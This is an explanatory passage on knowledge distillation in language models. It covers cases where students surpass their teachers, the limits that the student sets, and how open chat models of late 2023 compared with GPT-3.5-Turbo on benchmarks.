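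$$\log \pi = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}} + (\lambda - 1)\left(\log \pi_{\text{teacher}} - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}\right) + \text{constant}$$

If the teacher is twice as likely as the reference to check its result, a student with $\lambda = 2$ becomes even more likely than the teacher to do so. Yang and colleagues tested this by training copies of a 4-billion-parameter model separately on mathematics and programming, then using them as teachers for a single student. With $\lambda$ above 1, the student outperformed each teacher in its own field, which none of the other methods they compared did consistently.

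Students can also outperform the teacher for a while by accident. In *Beyond the Teacher*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) distilled a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model into a much smaller one on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks done through text commands. The teacher succeeded 68.9% of the time. The student started at 16.5%, rose to 82.8%, then fell to 73.7% as training continued.

A task with two decisions illustrates their explanation. The teacher gets each decision right 83% of the time, so it completes $0.83^2 = 68.9\%$ of tasks. The student starts at 99% on the first and 10% on the second, so it completes 9.9%. Training moves both accuracies toward 83%. If the weak decision improves much faster than the strong one declines, the student briefly does well on both and completes about 82% of tasks, before its accuracy on the first decision falls to the teacher's level. The loss falls steadily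 throughout, so it doesn't reveal this decline. In the real runs, the student at its peak solved 57.4% of the tasks the teacher usually failed and about 94% of those the teacher usually solved.

Zhong and colleagues then switched off the teacher's corrections wherever the student had succeeded with an action to which the teacher gave a lower probability, and kept such actions from becoming too improbable. The student finished at 88.9%, 20 points above its teacher. Without this change, the Gemma student averaged 56.0% over three benchmarks, the same as its teacher. The modified method requires information that doesn't come from the teacher, namely which attempts succeeded. A second student scored 5.5 points lower on average with reinforcement learning using the same information than with the modified method, so the teacher also contributed a good deal.

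*Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter student averaged 76.1% over six mathematics tasks, while its 30-billion-parameter teacher averaged 73.8%. With ordinary on-policy distillation, the same student scored below the teacher.

Some of the newest work again suggests that distillation has a limit, set by the student. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) finds that distillation raised students' success rate on the first try, but never to the rate they had already reached over many tries before distillation. Most of the gain was on problems they could already solve sometimes. Sharma and colleagues' condition applies here too, with the student's own samples marking the limit. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) taught four models either an artificial procedure or made-up facts. Accuracy on the procedure rose from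 near zero to above 95%, but accuracy on the facts stayed at or below about 30%.

A stronger teacher doesn't reliably produce a better student. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared several teachers for a 1.7-billion-parameter student, and the strongest was the least effective because its reasoning was too different from the student's. In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026), a teacher improved by reinforcement learning helped its students even when the training set contained only problems it had failed, while a teacher without that extra training didn't help even on problems it had solved. The students must have learned something like a way of working, which a student may apply more successfully than its teacher did.

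Training on the student's own answers is not always worthwhile. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) varied the source of the answers, the loss and the learning rate separately. It attributes several of the method's supposed advantages, such as less forgetting, to the learning rate.

### Did any open model of late 2023 outdo OpenAI's?

No open chat model of that time is known to have outperformed GPT-3.5-Turbo on all kinds of tasks, let alone GPT-4. Several outscored one or the other when GPT-4 graded the answers.

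Xwin-LM's 70-billion-parameter version scored slightly above GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, but both models won about 95% of their comparisons, so the ranking depended on the few dozen prompts that each lost. Zephyr beat GPT-3.5-Turbo on the same test by 1.2 points, about one standard error. Starling-7B's MT-Bench score fell between two published scores for GPT-3.5-Turbo. These are wins only in the weakest sense, and the grader was GPT-4, whose preferences or writing had helped train many of the models.

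Tülu 2+DPO 70B and the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo came closest to a tie in human voting. Tülu's Chatbot Arena rating was seven points lower, which implies that it would win 49% of votes between the two.

On tests with definite answers, the large Tülu 2's only real lead over the same version of GPT-3.5-Turbo was two points on MMLU. The model had almost the same lead before DPO, and since fine-tuning adds little knowledge, the lead probably comes mostly from Llama 2's pretraining. Tülu 2 trailed by about five points in arithmetic and reasoning, and by 15 points or more in programming and in languages other than English.

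These results are compatible with a ceiling at the teacher's level, but they don't show that the ceiling held the models back. A 7-billion-parameter model would probably have trailed GPT-3.5-Turbo in arithmetic whichever model it had learned from. The reasoning models distilled in 2025 from R1, a stronger teacher, beat GPT-4o by a wide margin on contest mathematics but did not reach R1's own score.
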